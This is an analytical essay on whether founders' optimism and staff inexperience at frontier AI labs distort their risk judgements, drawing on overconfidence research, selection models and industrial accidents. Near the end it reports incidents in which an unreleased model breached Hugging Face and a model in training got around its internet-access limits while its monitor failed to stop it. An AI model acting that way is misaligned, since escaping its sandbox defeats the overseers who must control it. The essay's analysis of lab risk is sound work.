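# Optimism and inexperience in AI labs, and how they affect the perception of risk

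## The claim and the terms it depends on

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models. Critics, some of them former employees, argue that these companies misjudge the dangers of their own technology because the founders are optimists and few of the staff have worked with anything that could kill people when it fails. Reuters reported in *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) that David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, made the argument about staff inexperience when he resigned in October 2026. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Most people at the labs remain confident that they can steer the technology, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026), while the companies admit the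 risk.

The claim concerns decisions about whether to train, test, release or halt work on a model. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It defines "deploying" a model as making it available to outsiders. Danger can begin before deployment. After their models misbehaved, Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their tests while they added monitoring, as PBS reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. OpenAI also shelved the launch of a model, Astra, that had failed the company's own safety tests, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*. Since the labs do sometimes hold back, the claim has to be about how well they judge when to do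 so.

### Hazard, risk and the decision to go ahead

When the Society for Risk Analysis was new, it set up a committee to define "risk". The committee worked for four years, gave up, and advised each author to choose a definition and explain it. Stan Kaplan told this story to the society in 1996, and *The Words of Risk Analysis* repeats it. A later committee produced a glossary, and most of the terms here follow it.

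A hazard is something that can cause harm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word in the same way. Risk perception is a judgement about that likelihood and severity. The *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a person's subjective appraisal of risk. The glossary treats risk acceptance as an attitude, the view that a risk is acceptable. For a company, the term is more useful if it means the decision to go ahead at a given level of perceived risk, because a decision is more likely than an attitude to leave a record. Risk appetite is how much risk an organisation will take on in pursuit of something it values. OPSS, the British product safety regulator, defines it in nearly the same words.

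Labs can differ in their perception of a risk, in their acceptance of it, or in both. Suppose a confident lab puts the chance of a serious accident at 1 per cent and would release its model at anything under 2. A worried lab puts the chance at 10 per cent and would release at anything under 15. Both release, and an observer who sees only the releases cannot tell the labs apart. If the true chance is 10 per cent, the confident lab has made a mistake about the facts and would not have released had it known the true chance. The worried lab estimated the chance correctly, so anyone who objects to its decision has to object to its values, or to its right to take that gamble with other people's lives.

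### Optimism and inexperience

Optimism here means expecting better outcomes than the available evidence warrants. *Rational Optimism*, a philosophical article, also describes optimistic expectations as commonly unsupported by the evidence or held against it. *Warmth and competence predict overoptimistic beliefs for out-group but not in-group members* sets out two ways psychologists measure this error. Absolute optimism is a forecast that is too favorable compared with an objective standard, such as the real odds of winning a lottery. Comparative optimism is the belief that one's own prospects are better than other people's.

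Enthusiasm about what AI can do is different from optimism about its effects on society. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, written in the week between leaving Google and starting at Anthropic, Nicholas Carlini reported that he was excited about the technology but pessimistic about what it would mean for society. A founder who expects AI systems to become enormously powerful may be frightened of them for that reason.

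Inexperience is a lack of practice in managing a given kind of hazard, regardless of intelligence or technical skill. Aven and colleagues' glossary distinguishes know-how, which is skill, from know-that, which is justified belief. An inexperienced team can have read everything about a hazard and still lack the know-how to manage it.

Optimism and inexperience are easy to confuse with other failings. For example, five managers might each be about to test a new model on a computer that should have no route to the internet. The optimistic manager knows that three of the last ten such set-ups leaked but expects this one to hold, for no particular reason. The inexperienced manager has read about the leaks but has never handled one, and it doesn't occur to her to have somebody watching overnight. The greedy manager expects a leak but runs the test anyway, because a delay would lose the company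 a contract. The reckless manager sees that the danger is serious but doesn't bother to check the connection. The merely ignorant manager never heard about the earlier leaks, and is the only one of the five whose failing could be corrected by an email about them.

Optimism and inexperience may also reinforce each other. *Age Group Differences in Household Accident Risk Perceptions* cites a major psychological review by Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd, which found that people are less comparatively optimistic about events they have already experienced and events they don't control. This suggests that someone who is in charge and has never been through a serious accident would be the most optimistic, though that extrapolates from everyday risks. People can also be unrealistically optimistic about one kind of event and pessimistic about another, so *Media intervention program for reducing unrealistic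 optimism bias* advises against treating unrealistic optimism as a personality trait. It would therefore not be enough to show that a founder is generally optimistic, because the optimism has to concern the danger in question.

### Five premises

The critics' claim is a chain of steps, the first of which is that founders are more optimistic than the evidence warrants. A record of forecasts would support this if they were written down beforehand and proved too optimistic more often than bad luck can explain. Forecasts that were right on average would count against it. No such record can exist yet for catastrophe, because a year without disaster doesn't refute a founder who gave it a 10 per cent chance. The test has to use more ordinary predictions, such as when a product will be ready or how often a safeguard will fail.

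The next premise is that labs lack experience with dangerous technology. This is the easiest of the five to check, at least in principle, because one can look at who has authority over training and release and where they worked before. Finding few people from aviation or nuclear power in those posts would support the premise, as would accidents of a type that those industries learned long ago to prevent. Finding many would count against it. Evidence that their skills don't carry over to AI would also count against it, because the lack of experience would then be real but explain nothing.

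The claim also assumes that a founder's traits become traits of the organisation. Evidence for this would be hiring, promotion and internal rules that reflect the founder's outlook and persist after the founder leaves. If labs with very different founders behave alike, that counts against the premise and suggests that something they share, such as competition or the need for capital, explains their behaviour.

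The traits must also change decisions. The premise is that optimism and inexperience lower the risk that a lab perceives, raise the risk that it accepts, and weaken its response to warnings. Internal risk estimates well below those of outsiders with the same data would support the first part. Accepted risk could rise separately, if people who expect vast benefits will tolerate more danger to get them. The best evidence of a weakened response to warnings would be a case in which a warning reached the people in charge and they explained it away. The strongest evidence against the premise would be private risk estimates as high as the critics'. Money, competition and deliberate risk-taking can all lead to the same releases that optimism would, and only the internal record of what people believed can distinguish these causes.

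The last premise is that structured dissent can offset these errors. Structured dissent means any arrangement that makes disagreement part of the decision process instead of leaving it to individual courage. Controlled comparisons would support this premise if groups with built-in critics judged better than groups without them, as would documented cases of a lab reversing a decision because of an objection. Evidence that groups listen to the objection, feel they have done their duty and proceed with more confidence than before would count against it. If this premise is false but the rest of the claim is true, the labs have a problem that internal argument can't fix.

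### Critch's list of biases

A version of the claim existed well before the recent resignations. In 2018 Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, drafted an overview of the psychological biases he expected to distort developers' judgement. He meant it for *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a long research agenda, but a prospective co-author asked him to take it out, worried that academic AI researchers would know too little about cognitive science. The co-author later withdrew from the project. Critch eventually published the passage separately as *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk*.

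The draft deals with AI so powerful that humanity could not stop it from transforming the world once somebody had deployed it. Developers could fail to notice that their system had this power. Or they could notice, and overestimate how well its behaviour fitted human survival. Without a mature science for settling either question they would fall back on intuition, and Critch picked biases that he thought had held up while many other findings in psychology were failing to replicate:

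- Optimism bias is the tendency to think oneself less at risk than one's peers. Developers might believe their system safer than a rival's, or believe that it could harm some people but never themselves.
- The mere-exposure effect is a growing liking for whatever one sees often. Critch cites a review of 208 experiments, and suggests that months of work with a system could incline its makers to think it safe.
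- Escalation of commitment is the habit of persisting with a failing course because of what one has already put into it. A team with a powerful system that resists control might keep patching the design when it should drop it.
- The illusion of control is an inflated expectation of one's own success.
- Scope insensitivity is a failure of intuition to register orders of magnitude, so that a disaster a thousand times larger does not feel a thousand times worse.

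Critch's list of biases is only suggestive evidence about AI labs. The studies he cites that come closest to a lab setting are those on escalation, some of which looked at software teams. Liking something is also different from believing it is safe. Scope insensitivity can make people overestimate a risk as well as underestimate it, as Critch grants, and *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk* makes a related argument against people who worry about AI: those who find it absurd to write down a probability with thirty zeros after the decimal point will overestimate very unlikely dangers. One reader of Critch's post objected that he had left out the most important bias, motivated reasoning, which is the tendency to believe what suits us. That omission matters here because motivated reasoning links optimism to financial interest. The list also leaves out inexperience. Critch worried that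 nobody had the relevant science, whereas Robinson worries that other industries have the relevant skill and the labs haven't hired people with it.

The published agenda kept the categories that the biases were meant to explain. It separates disasters in which the developers fail to recognise the danger from those in which they voluntarily permit the release, and it names races between teams as a condition that makes failures of recognition more likely. Its examples of voluntary release are indifference, malice and confusion. A team that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten and proceeds for the benefits doesn't quite fit any of these, though some lab employees now describe roughly that position as their own.

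Even the item most central to the critics' case is in dispute. Suppose that 5 people in 100 will get a certain disease, that everyone knows whether they are among the five, and that each person rates their own risk against the average person's, from −3 to +3. Ninety-five correctly answer "below average", say −1, and five correctly answer +3. The mean is −0.8, which looks like optimism across the group although nobody has made a mistake. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) reports five studies that controlled for statistical artefacts of this kind and found no remaining optimism. In two of the studies, people overestimated severe outcomes relative to neutral ones. By contrast, *Risk perception and optimism during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* reports comparative optimism about catching the virus and about infecting others, and replicates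 the result in new samples. The replication shows that the pattern is stable, but it doesn't by itself rule out a statistical artefact. It is safer to set comparative ratings aside and check forecasts against what happened.

### How far to trust each kind of evidence

Official inquiries are the best source for finding out what a company knew and why it went ahead, because investigators with legal powers can compel documents and testimony and check witnesses' accounts against each other. But inquiries follow disasters, so a company with the same culture and better luck never gets one, and warnings look clearer to investigators who know the outcome. The famous inquiries also concern spacecraft, reactors and oil rigs, so their lessons apply to AI only by analogy. A report that a government merely commissions deserves less weight. One such report, described in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety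 Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024), recorded serious concerns among lab workers, but its evidence is mostly employee testimony.

Leaked messages come next. People wrote them at the time, usually without the public in mind, so they are the most direct evidence of private belief short of an inquiry. But whoever leaks them chooses which ones to release, and some were written to persuade. In 2023, for example, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, sent fellow board members secret memos about the company's leadership as part of an effort to decide whether Sam Altman should stay.

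Unlike a leaked message, a survey can show how common a view is. Its results depend on who answers and whether they report their beliefs honestly, and questions that involve comparing oneself with others are subject to the artefact that Harris and colleagues identified. In an anonymous survey of lab staff, asking for numerical estimates of specific harms would be much more informative than asking whether they were "concerned".

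Laboratory experiments should be rated on a separate scale. Random assignment makes them the strongest evidence that one thing causes another, so they matter most for the premise about structured dissent. They are weak evidence about any particular company, because the participants are students who spend an hour on an invented problem and have no shares, rivals or colleagues to disappoint.

Accounts by people who have left rank lowest as evidence when they stand alone. Leavers know the place from the inside, but those who quit in protest are the ones who disagreed, and some are campaigning. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that Robinson acknowledged hiring a PR firm but insisted that the decision to speak was his own. Such accounts are much stronger when somebody who stayed confirms them. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic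 in September 2026, he wrote that the teams building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, answered that he and others do worry about this, and that he put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). His reply confirms that he and some colleagues are worried, but not that the worry is general, and his timeframe is longer than Coxon's.

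The labs' own statements need similar care. OpenAI and Anthropic will have to disclose risks to investors before they sell shares to the public, as Fortune (2026) noted, and lawyers who draft such disclosures have reason to list every danger they can think of. A safety report, by contrast, can be too hopeful and still comply with the law. California now forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

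## How optimistic founders are, and why

Psychologists have mostly studied unwarranted optimism under the name of overconfidence, and for decades they used that one word for several different mistakes. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), separated them and illustrated each with a ten-question quiz:

- Overestimation is believing that one's own performance or chance of success is higher than it is. A student who thinks he got five answers right when he got three has overestimated his score.
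- Overplacement is believing that one is better than others when one is not, or by more than one is. A student who thinks she came top when half the class beat her has overplaced herself.
- Overprecision is being surer of one's estimates than their accuracy justifies. If 100 students are each 90 per cent sure that they scored below five, about ten should turn out to be wrong. If 20 of them scored above five, the students were overprecise.

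A lab could make any of these mistakes about danger. It could overestimate how often its safeguards will hold. It could overplace itself by concluding that the technology is safer in its hands than in a rival's. Or it could settle on a 1 to 2 per cent chance of a serious accident when the evidence is consistent with anything from 0.1 to 20 per cent.

On hard tasks, people often overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they often underestimate their scores but believe they did better. Moore and Healy explain this by treating a person's score as the sum of how easy the quiz is for everyone and how well she does relative to others. Before starting, she expects to score 5 out of 10. Afterwards, her impression of her score is right on average but noisy, so she sensibly estimates a score between that impression and 5.

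How far she moves depends on three variances, which measure her uncertainty about the quiz (v_S), the spread of relative skill (v_L) and the noise in her impression (v_E). Her guess about her own score moves the fraction (v_S + v_L)/(v_S + v_L + v_E) of the way from 5 to her impression. Her guess about anybody else's moves only v_S/(v_S + v_L + v_E) of the way, because her impression carries no information about that person's skill. If the variances are, say, 2, 1 and 1, the fractions are three quarters and one half. On a hard quiz where everybody gets 1, she will guess 2 for herself and 3 for the others. On an easy quiz where everybody gets 9, she will guess 8 for herself and 7 for the others. She therefore overestimates her own score on the hard quiz and overplaces herself on the easy one, even though the model gives her no vanity.

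This makes it harder to infer from founders' optimism about business that they underestimate the risk of catastrophe. The model predicts that founders will overestimate their chances of building a successful company because doing so is hard. But people tend to be too pessimistic about avoiding a rare disaster, which is easy in the sense that the good outcome is much more likely. Moore and Healy cite studies in which people overestimated their chances of being hurt in a terrorist attack, getting cancer or dying within the year. The model could still support the critics if AI turned out to be much more dangerous than its makers had expected, because the makers' estimates would then lag behind the evidence, just as the student's guess lags behind her bad score.

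### What founders believe about their chances

The best-known figures on founders' optimism come from Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*. In May 1985 they surveyed 2,994 members of an American small-business association who had recently become owners. About 64 per cent had started their firms and 30 per cent had bought them, and the median owner had been in business for a year. Each owner gave the odds that their own business would succeed, from 0 to 10 chances in 10, and then the odds for "any business like yours".

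Of the founders surveyed, 81 per cent put their own firm's odds of success at 7 in 10 or better, and a third put them at 10 in 10. The average was 8.1. They gave businesses like theirs an average of 5.9, and only 39 per cent put those odds at 7 or better. Sixty-eight per cent thought their own odds were better than their peers', and 5 per cent thought they were worse.

The gap between the two averages is more informative than the 68 per cent, which may reflect the statistical artefact that Harris and colleagues identified. If the sample is representative and owners rate their own odds at 8.1 out of 10 on average, their ratings for businesses like theirs should also average 8.1. The sample wasn't perfectly representative, since most of these firms had already survived several months and some of their peers had presumably closed in that time. I doubt this explains the whole gap of more than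 two chances in ten, but it could explain some of it.

Cooper and colleagues also expected the better-prepared owners to be more hopeful, but for the most part they weren't. Nine facts about the owner and the firm, such as education, earlier ownership, number of partners and starting capital, together explained about 1 per cent of the variation in the answers. This is probably the most useful finding for the critics, because it shows that owners with better reasons for confidence were hardly more confident, whatever the right level of confidence was.

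It is harder to say whether 8.1 was too high. Cooper and colleagues compared it with older studies in which 50 to 71 per cent of businesses closed or changed hands within about five years. But a business that changes hands has not necessarily failed, since the owner may have sold it at a profit. Hogarth and Karelaia, in *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*, cite a later estimate that about half of firms exit within four years and that the owners regard about two thirds of those exits as failures, which gives a failure rate of 33 per cent. By that estimate, the average owner was too hopeful by about 14 percentage points, compared with at least 30 using the older studies. Cooper and colleagues did not follow the firms, so their survey can't show whether the most hopeful owners failed more often.

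The owners answered the survey after they had invested their savings, and the median owner was working 60 hours a week or more. People tend to exaggerate the merits of an option once they have chosen it, and Cooper and colleagues suspected that this explained much of the optimism. If so, the survey is better evidence of how commitment affects people than of who becomes a founder.

In 1997, Lowell Busenitz and Jay Barney compared 124 founders with 95 managers from large companies. They asked each person which of two causes of death was more common in the United States and how sure they were of the answer. The founders' confidence exceeded their accuracy by more than the managers' did. Arend, Cao and colleagues (2016) repeated the comparison with a wider and more current survey in *Looking Upstream and Downstream in Entrepreneurial Cognition*. *Differences between entrepreneurs and managers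 in large organizations*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication and counts it as successful.

So the difference between founders and managers looks real, but it is hard to say which mistake it reflects. Someone who is too sure of her answers to two-choice questions is both overestimating her score and being overprecise about her knowledge, and Moore and Healy criticise this style of question for not separating the two. The study also can't show whether founding a company makes people more confident or whether more confident people are likelier to start one.

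Robert Lowe and Arvids Ziedonis (2006) studied what firms did rather than what founders said. They compared inventions that the University of California had licensed to start-ups with ones it had licensed to established companies. If founders were more optimistic at the outset, the start-ups should have taken on worse inventions and earned less from them, but their inventions did no worse. The start-ups did keep working for longer on inventions that eventually failed. Optimism after they had begun could explain this, but so could a small company having only one product and nothing else to turn to.

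### Who decides to compete

In 1999 Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo published an experiment in which, unlike in a survey, overconfident people could lose money. Players decided at the same time whether to enter a market with room for a known number of winners. The highest-ranked entrants shared a prize, and those who ranked too low lost money. The ranking was random in some rounds and depended on skill at a quiz or puzzles in others. More players entered when it depended on skill. Most players forecast the number of entrants well, so they had not overlooked the competition but seem to have thought they would beat it.

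Over-entry was worse when Camerer and Lovallo recruited volunteers who knew in advance that skill would count. These players made too little allowance for everybody else having volunteered for the same reason. An AI founder may likewise be much more capable than the public but no more capable than the founders of rival labs.

*Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry* (Cain, Moore and Haran, 2015) examines which kind of overconfidence leads people to enter markets. In the first experiment, 160 people took an easy quiz and a hard one. Each then chose between two prize draws, one tied to each quiz, in which a higher rank on that quiz earned more tickets. The averages followed the usual pattern. People underestimated their scores on the easy quiz, guessing 5.86 when they scored 6.96, and overestimated them on the hard quiz, guessing 4.60 when they scored 3.61. They overplaced themselves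 on the easy quiz, meaning they ranked themselves too high relative to others, and slightly underplaced themselves on the hard one.

Of the 160 players, 107 chose the easy draw, although they should have crowded into the hard one if overestimation led people to compete. The average entrant in the easy draw could expect to win $2.52, against $5.09 in the hard draw, and 74 of the 107 would have done better to switch. Doubling the prize made almost no difference, and the players had predicted that the easy draw would be more crowded. From this and two further studies, one of them using data on real industries, Cain and colleagues concluded that people enter where they think they are better than others. Overestimation had either no relation to entry or a negative one.

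Few markets are harder than training frontier models. Cain and colleagues expect hard markets to attract a minority who believe, perhaps correctly, that they are better than their rivals at the task. We should therefore expect to find founders there who are convinced that their company will handle a dangerous technology more responsibly than the others. Such a founder could be right about that and still be wrong about the danger, because even the most careful of five labs may not be careful enough.

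### Optimism and results

*Entrepreneurs' Optimism and New Venture Performance* (Hmieleski and Baron, 2009) found that more optimistic founders had companies with slower growth in revenue and employment. It measured dispositional optimism, a general tendency to expect good outcomes even without rational grounds, in 207 entrepreneurs whose firms were 5.7 years old on average, according to *Optimism*, a blog post about the study. The relationship was stronger in fast-changing industries and among founders who had started companies before. These results bear on the argument that optimism gets companies through bad years in which a realist would have failed, although the study measured growth rather than survival.

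The second of these results is surprising, since one might expect experience to teach founders caution. Perhaps people who have founded several companies trust their own judgement more and listen less to others. The result suggests that having run earlier start-ups would not protect the head of an AI lab from excessive optimism. But this is a correlation, and slow growth is a very different outcome from an accident. Another study, *Thanks, but No Thanks*, reports the opposite result, that founders benefit from being highly optimistic. It also links optimism to taking less outside funding and choosing to "go it alone". If that habit extended to outside advice, it would matter more to safety than revenue does.

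All of these studies concern optimism about business, but the critics' argument requires founders to be wrong about danger. Li (2024), a research poster from the University of California, Berkeley, compared people's overconfidence when forecasting baseball, solving pattern puzzles and guessing weights. Overestimation and overplacement were not stable from task to task. Overprecision might be, depending on how it is measured. If these results hold up, a founder's absurd revenue forecast is little reason to think he underestimates the risk of an accident, but a founder who was much too sure of his revenue forecast may well be too sure of his accident forecast. He could be overestimating or underestimating that risk.

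### How unbiased people come to look overconfident

Hogarth and Karelaia doubt that the founder studies show a bias. In their model, a market rewards anyone whose skill is above some threshold. Potential founders' estimates of their own skill are often wrong but are right on average, and those whose estimates are high enough enter. Some people overestimate themselves, enter and fail. Others underestimate themselves and stay out. A survey of founders misses the second group, so it finds many people who overestimate their skill.

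Hogarth and Karelaia simulated market entry with 50,000 populations of 100 people each. In a market where only the top 16 per cent could succeed, 84 per cent of entrants failed when people's estimates of their skill had no correlation with their real skill. When the correlation was 0.9, the failure rate fell to 8 per cent. Even with self-estimates set 0.9 standard deviations too low, and a correlation of 0.5, 22 per cent of entrants to the same market failed. The model also predicts that founders will look most overconfident just after a technology changes, when nobody can judge their own skill well.

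They use the same reasoning against Camerer and Lovallo. When players are ranked at random, a player has no reason to think she will do well, and in a small market she should stay out. If the ranking depends on skill, a player who has some evidence that she is good should enter. More entry in the skill rounds could therefore be sensible. Cooper's survey has a related problem, because it left out everyone who had thought about starting a business and decided against it.

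I think the argument that self-selection makes founders look overconfident succeeds against a careless reading of the surveys, but it tacitly assumes that founders don't discount their impressions of their own skill. Suppose an entrant's impression is that her skill is two standard deviations above average, in a population where impressions and skill have a correlation of 0.5. The best estimate of her true skill is only one standard deviation above average. If she tells a surveyor "two", she will look overconfident. If she discounts her impression and says "one", she will be right on average, as will other entrants who do the same. Hogarth and Karelaia would call the failure to discount fallible judgement, while a critic might reasonably call it optimism. Either way, entrants who don't discount overestimate their skill, and people who bear the consequences of a founder's decision may not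 much care whether the cause is a bias or a sorting process.

In 2004 the economist Eric Van den Steen had described a more general version, "rational overoptimism", that applies even to one person choosing among several options. Suppose a founder has five equally good plans and misjudges each at random, overrating some and underrating others. She picks the plan that looks best, which is usually the one she has overrated the most. She then expects more from it than it will deliver, even though she has no general tendency to overrate plans. The more plans she considers, and the harder they are to judge, the larger the disappointment. In Van den Steen's model, people start from different beliefs and are willing to go on disagreeing, so she doesn't lower her estimate because other people doubt it.

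### When the most hopeful team builds

Van den Steen's founder chooses among plans, but with a dangerous technology the selection is usually among people, because several groups look at the same plan and only one has to go ahead to expose everybody to the danger. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, applies it to AI by imagining a founder who is indifferent to profit, sincerely believes he has made superhuman AI safe, and releases it against the advice of the few outsiders who can see what he is doing. The more such founders there are, the more likely it is that at least one makes a catastrophic mistake, however good their intentions. If each independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that the release is safe, the chance that at least one does so is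 23 per cent with five founders and 40 per cent with ten.

Suppose several teams estimate the same danger, and the team with the lowest estimate builds. Each estimate equals the true danger plus an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, so no team is biased. The lowest of five draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.16 below the mean, so with five teams the builder underestimates the danger by about 1.16σ on average. With ten teams, the average underestimate is about 1.54σ.

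Suppose the true chance of disaster is 10 per cent and σ is half a power of ten, so that a typical team is wrong by a factor of about three. The most hopeful of five teams will typically put the chance near 2.6 per cent, and the most hopeful of ten near 1.7 per cent. If every team refused to build when it put the chance above 3 per cent, the typical team would refuse, but a more hopeful team would probably build the technology anyway.

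| Number of teams | Builder's expected error, independent errors | Builder's expected error, half the error variance shared | Typical error if teams average their independent estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ too low | 0.40σ too low | 0.71σ either way |
| 5 | 1.16σ too low | 0.82σ too low | 0.45σ either way |
| 10 | 1.54σ too low | 1.09σ too low | 0.32σ either way |
| 20 | 1.87σ too low | 1.32σ too low | 0.22σ either way |

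Real labs' errors are correlated, because the labs read the same papers, run similar tests and hire each other's staff. If a fraction ρ of the error variance is common to all the teams, the selection effect is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), as in the third column. The teams disagree less, so the most hopeful one stands out less, but when the shared error is optimistic, every team makes it and none of them objects.

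The teams do much better if they exchange their estimates and act on the average. If their errors are independent, the average is as likely to be too high as too low, and with ten teams its typical error is only about a third of a single team's. This helps only if the labs tell their competitors the truth. A lab has a reason to exaggerate the danger if it wants its rivals to slow down, or to play it down if it wants to be left alone. Trout mentions distrust between competitors and antitrust law as further obstacles, and sees the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as at best the beginning of a solution.

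A team can also correct for the effect by itself. It should reason that its decision matters most if every other team holds back, and that its own estimate is then probably the lowest. With five teams, each would add 1.16σ to its estimate before deciding. The most hopeful team would still have the lowest estimate, but that estimate would be right on average. Experienced bidders at auctions similarly bid below their own valuation, because the winner tends to be whoever overvalued the goods the most. Trout argues that insurers have learned the same lesson and charge more for risks they are unsure about.

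The correction requires a team to know how wrong estimates of this kind usually are, and overprecision leads teams to underestimate this. A team that thinks its typical error is half as large as it really is will make half the correction it needs. The correction also depends on how many people judged the danger. Perhaps five companies are racing to train the largest models, but many more people could have started such a company, thought about the danger and decided against it, and they count too. With 100 independent judges, the most hopeful estimate of the danger is 2.5σ too low. That correction is surely too large for AI, since most of those people could never have raised the money, but counting only the companies that exist makes it too small.

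### Is the fastest builder the most mistaken?

Trout writes that the competitor most willing to build the most powerful AI agents fastest, in pursuit of market dominance, is probably also the one who most underestimates the risks. He makes this claim in one sentence of a long article about insurance, as a version of the auction problem, and gives no data on AI founders. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and argues in the article for compulsory insurance of frontier labs, though the company did not fund the research.

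Trout writes that technology founders are famously optimistic and overconfident, and that they seek risk more than other people do. The evidence for the claim about risk is weaker than Trout suggests. Most of the studies that Hogarth and Karelaia cite found founders no fonder of risk than anybody else, and one found them more averse to it, though these studies left out founders who had already failed. Trout's point about investors is better supported. Venture capitalists make most of their returns from a few enormous successes, so they push companies towards long shots and very rapid growth. Hogarth and Karelaia add that investors look for self-confidence when they choose whom to back. A founder who tells investors that the technology may not be safe to build may therefore never get the chance to build it quickly.

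Inferring that the fastest lab is the most mistaken also requires speed to depend mainly on how dangerous a lab thinks its work is. But speed also depends on other things that differ between labs, including chips, cash, talent and willingness to accept a risk they have estimated correctly. Suppose a lab's speed is the sum of how much it underestimates the danger, which has a standard deviation of σ, and everything else, which has a standard deviation of τ and is independent of the first term. The fastest of five labs then underestimates the danger by 1.16σ × σ/√(σ² + τ²) on average. That is 0.82σ if τ equals σ, and 0.37σ if τ is three times σ, which seems more realistic to me because the industry depends so heavily on computing power.

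Under these assumptions, Trout is right about the direction, but "probably the most mistaken" is too strong. With two labs, the faster one is also the more hopeful 75 per cent of the time when τ equals σ, and 60 per cent of the time when τ is three times σ. With more labs, the fastest is still more likely than any other to be the most hopeful, but that probability can easily fall below one half.

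Fear can also speed people up, although the calculation assumes that it slows them down. A founder who thinks AI is extremely dangerous may hurry if they expect someone less careful to build it first. In that case, the fastest lab could be the one whose founders are most afraid. Hubinger voiced a fear of extinction while working at Anthropic, which at least shows that someone can fear the worst and still work at a fast lab.

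Where the selection effect operates, it should last longest for rare disasters, the dangers that matter most. Trout points out that companies can quickly correct their estimates of frequent harms. A lab that underestimates how often users will trick its chatbot into giving forbidden answers will find out within days of a release. It gets no such correction for a disaster that might happen once in twenty years. After several years without one, the most optimistic lab will seem to its staff and investors to have been right.

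## Inexperience with dangerous technology

Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, had been producing for more than eleven years when it burned in July 1988 and killed 167 people. Until that evening, its record would have reassured almost anyone. Engineers who have worked in such industries know that a decade without a disaster is weak evidence of safety, and critics of the AI labs complain that too few people there have learned this from their own work. The complaint conflates several kinds of inexperience, which need different remedies.

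Sometimes a hazard is so new that nobody has experience of it. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test on Bikini Atoll in 1954. The designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation. The designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing, but when fast neutrons hit it, it produced tritium, which fed the explosion. They were among the most experienced bomb designers in the world, and hiring another veteran would probably not have helped.

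In other cases the knowledge exists but the people in charge lack it. Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died. Earlier models had hardware interlocks, devices that physically blocked the beam when the settings were wrong. The manufacturer left these out and relied on software to do the same job, although safety engineers already knew that a safeguard should not share the weaknesses of the system it protects. In an investigation published in 1993, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reported that an older machine had contained some of the same software errors, which nobody had noticed because its interlocks had kept them from hurting anyone.

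A person can also know all the methods without ever having seen an organisation fail. The Piper Alpha oil platform had a written permit system meant to stop anyone from starting equipment that was under repair. On the day of the fire, one crew removed a safety valve from a pump. The night shift didn't know this and started the pump, and the leaking gas ignited. Lord Cullen's public inquiry found that staff had routinely ignored parts of the permit procedure. A newcomer who read the manual would have thought the platform well protected, but somebody who had watched another permit system decay would have asked to see last week's permits.

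A brilliant AI researcher can be inexperienced in all of these ways. Suppose she has invented a better method of training agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), and she leaves one training over a weekend on computers that should have no internet access. She can't know whether a model this capable will try to reach the internet, because nobody has trained one before. She has set up a firewall and a monitor, but both read the same configuration file, so one typing error can disable both. A safety engineer would call this a common-cause failure and look for it early. She also assumes that a colleague will act on an alert at three in the morning, because she has never worked in a team that had so many false alarms that people slept through them.

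A good colleague could fix the shared file in an afternoon. The alarm problem is harder to fix and takes drills and people who have seen alarms fail. Only research and wide safety margins help with the uncertainty about what the model will do, and a nuclear engineer would know little more about that than she does.

### Robinson's essay

David Robinson published his reasons for leaving OpenAI in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. According to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, he had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. After three and a half years, he was one of its longest-serving employees. That such a short tenure was among the longest is evidence of inexperience, since few of his colleagues could have remembered how the company handled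 an incident five years earlier.

His central argument is about trial and error, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment. In a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes, he wrote that this approach, "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. A company that relies on failures to reveal problems will keep having them, and it can do more harm even as it gets better at avoiding them. If the number of failures a year falls from eight to four to two, while the average damage per failure triples each time, the total damage rises from 8 units to 12 to 18.

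Robinson's examples came from the months before he left. One was the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by an unreleased OpenAI model. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, describes another, which came after OpenAI had tightened its safeguards. A model in training got around the limits on its internet access, and the monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down automatically, which it was designed to do. Anthropic admitted that it had accidentally switched off some of its own protections through a configuration error. Robinson called such mistakes typical and, as quoted in Japan Today, attributed them to "the speed and flexibility with which people operate".

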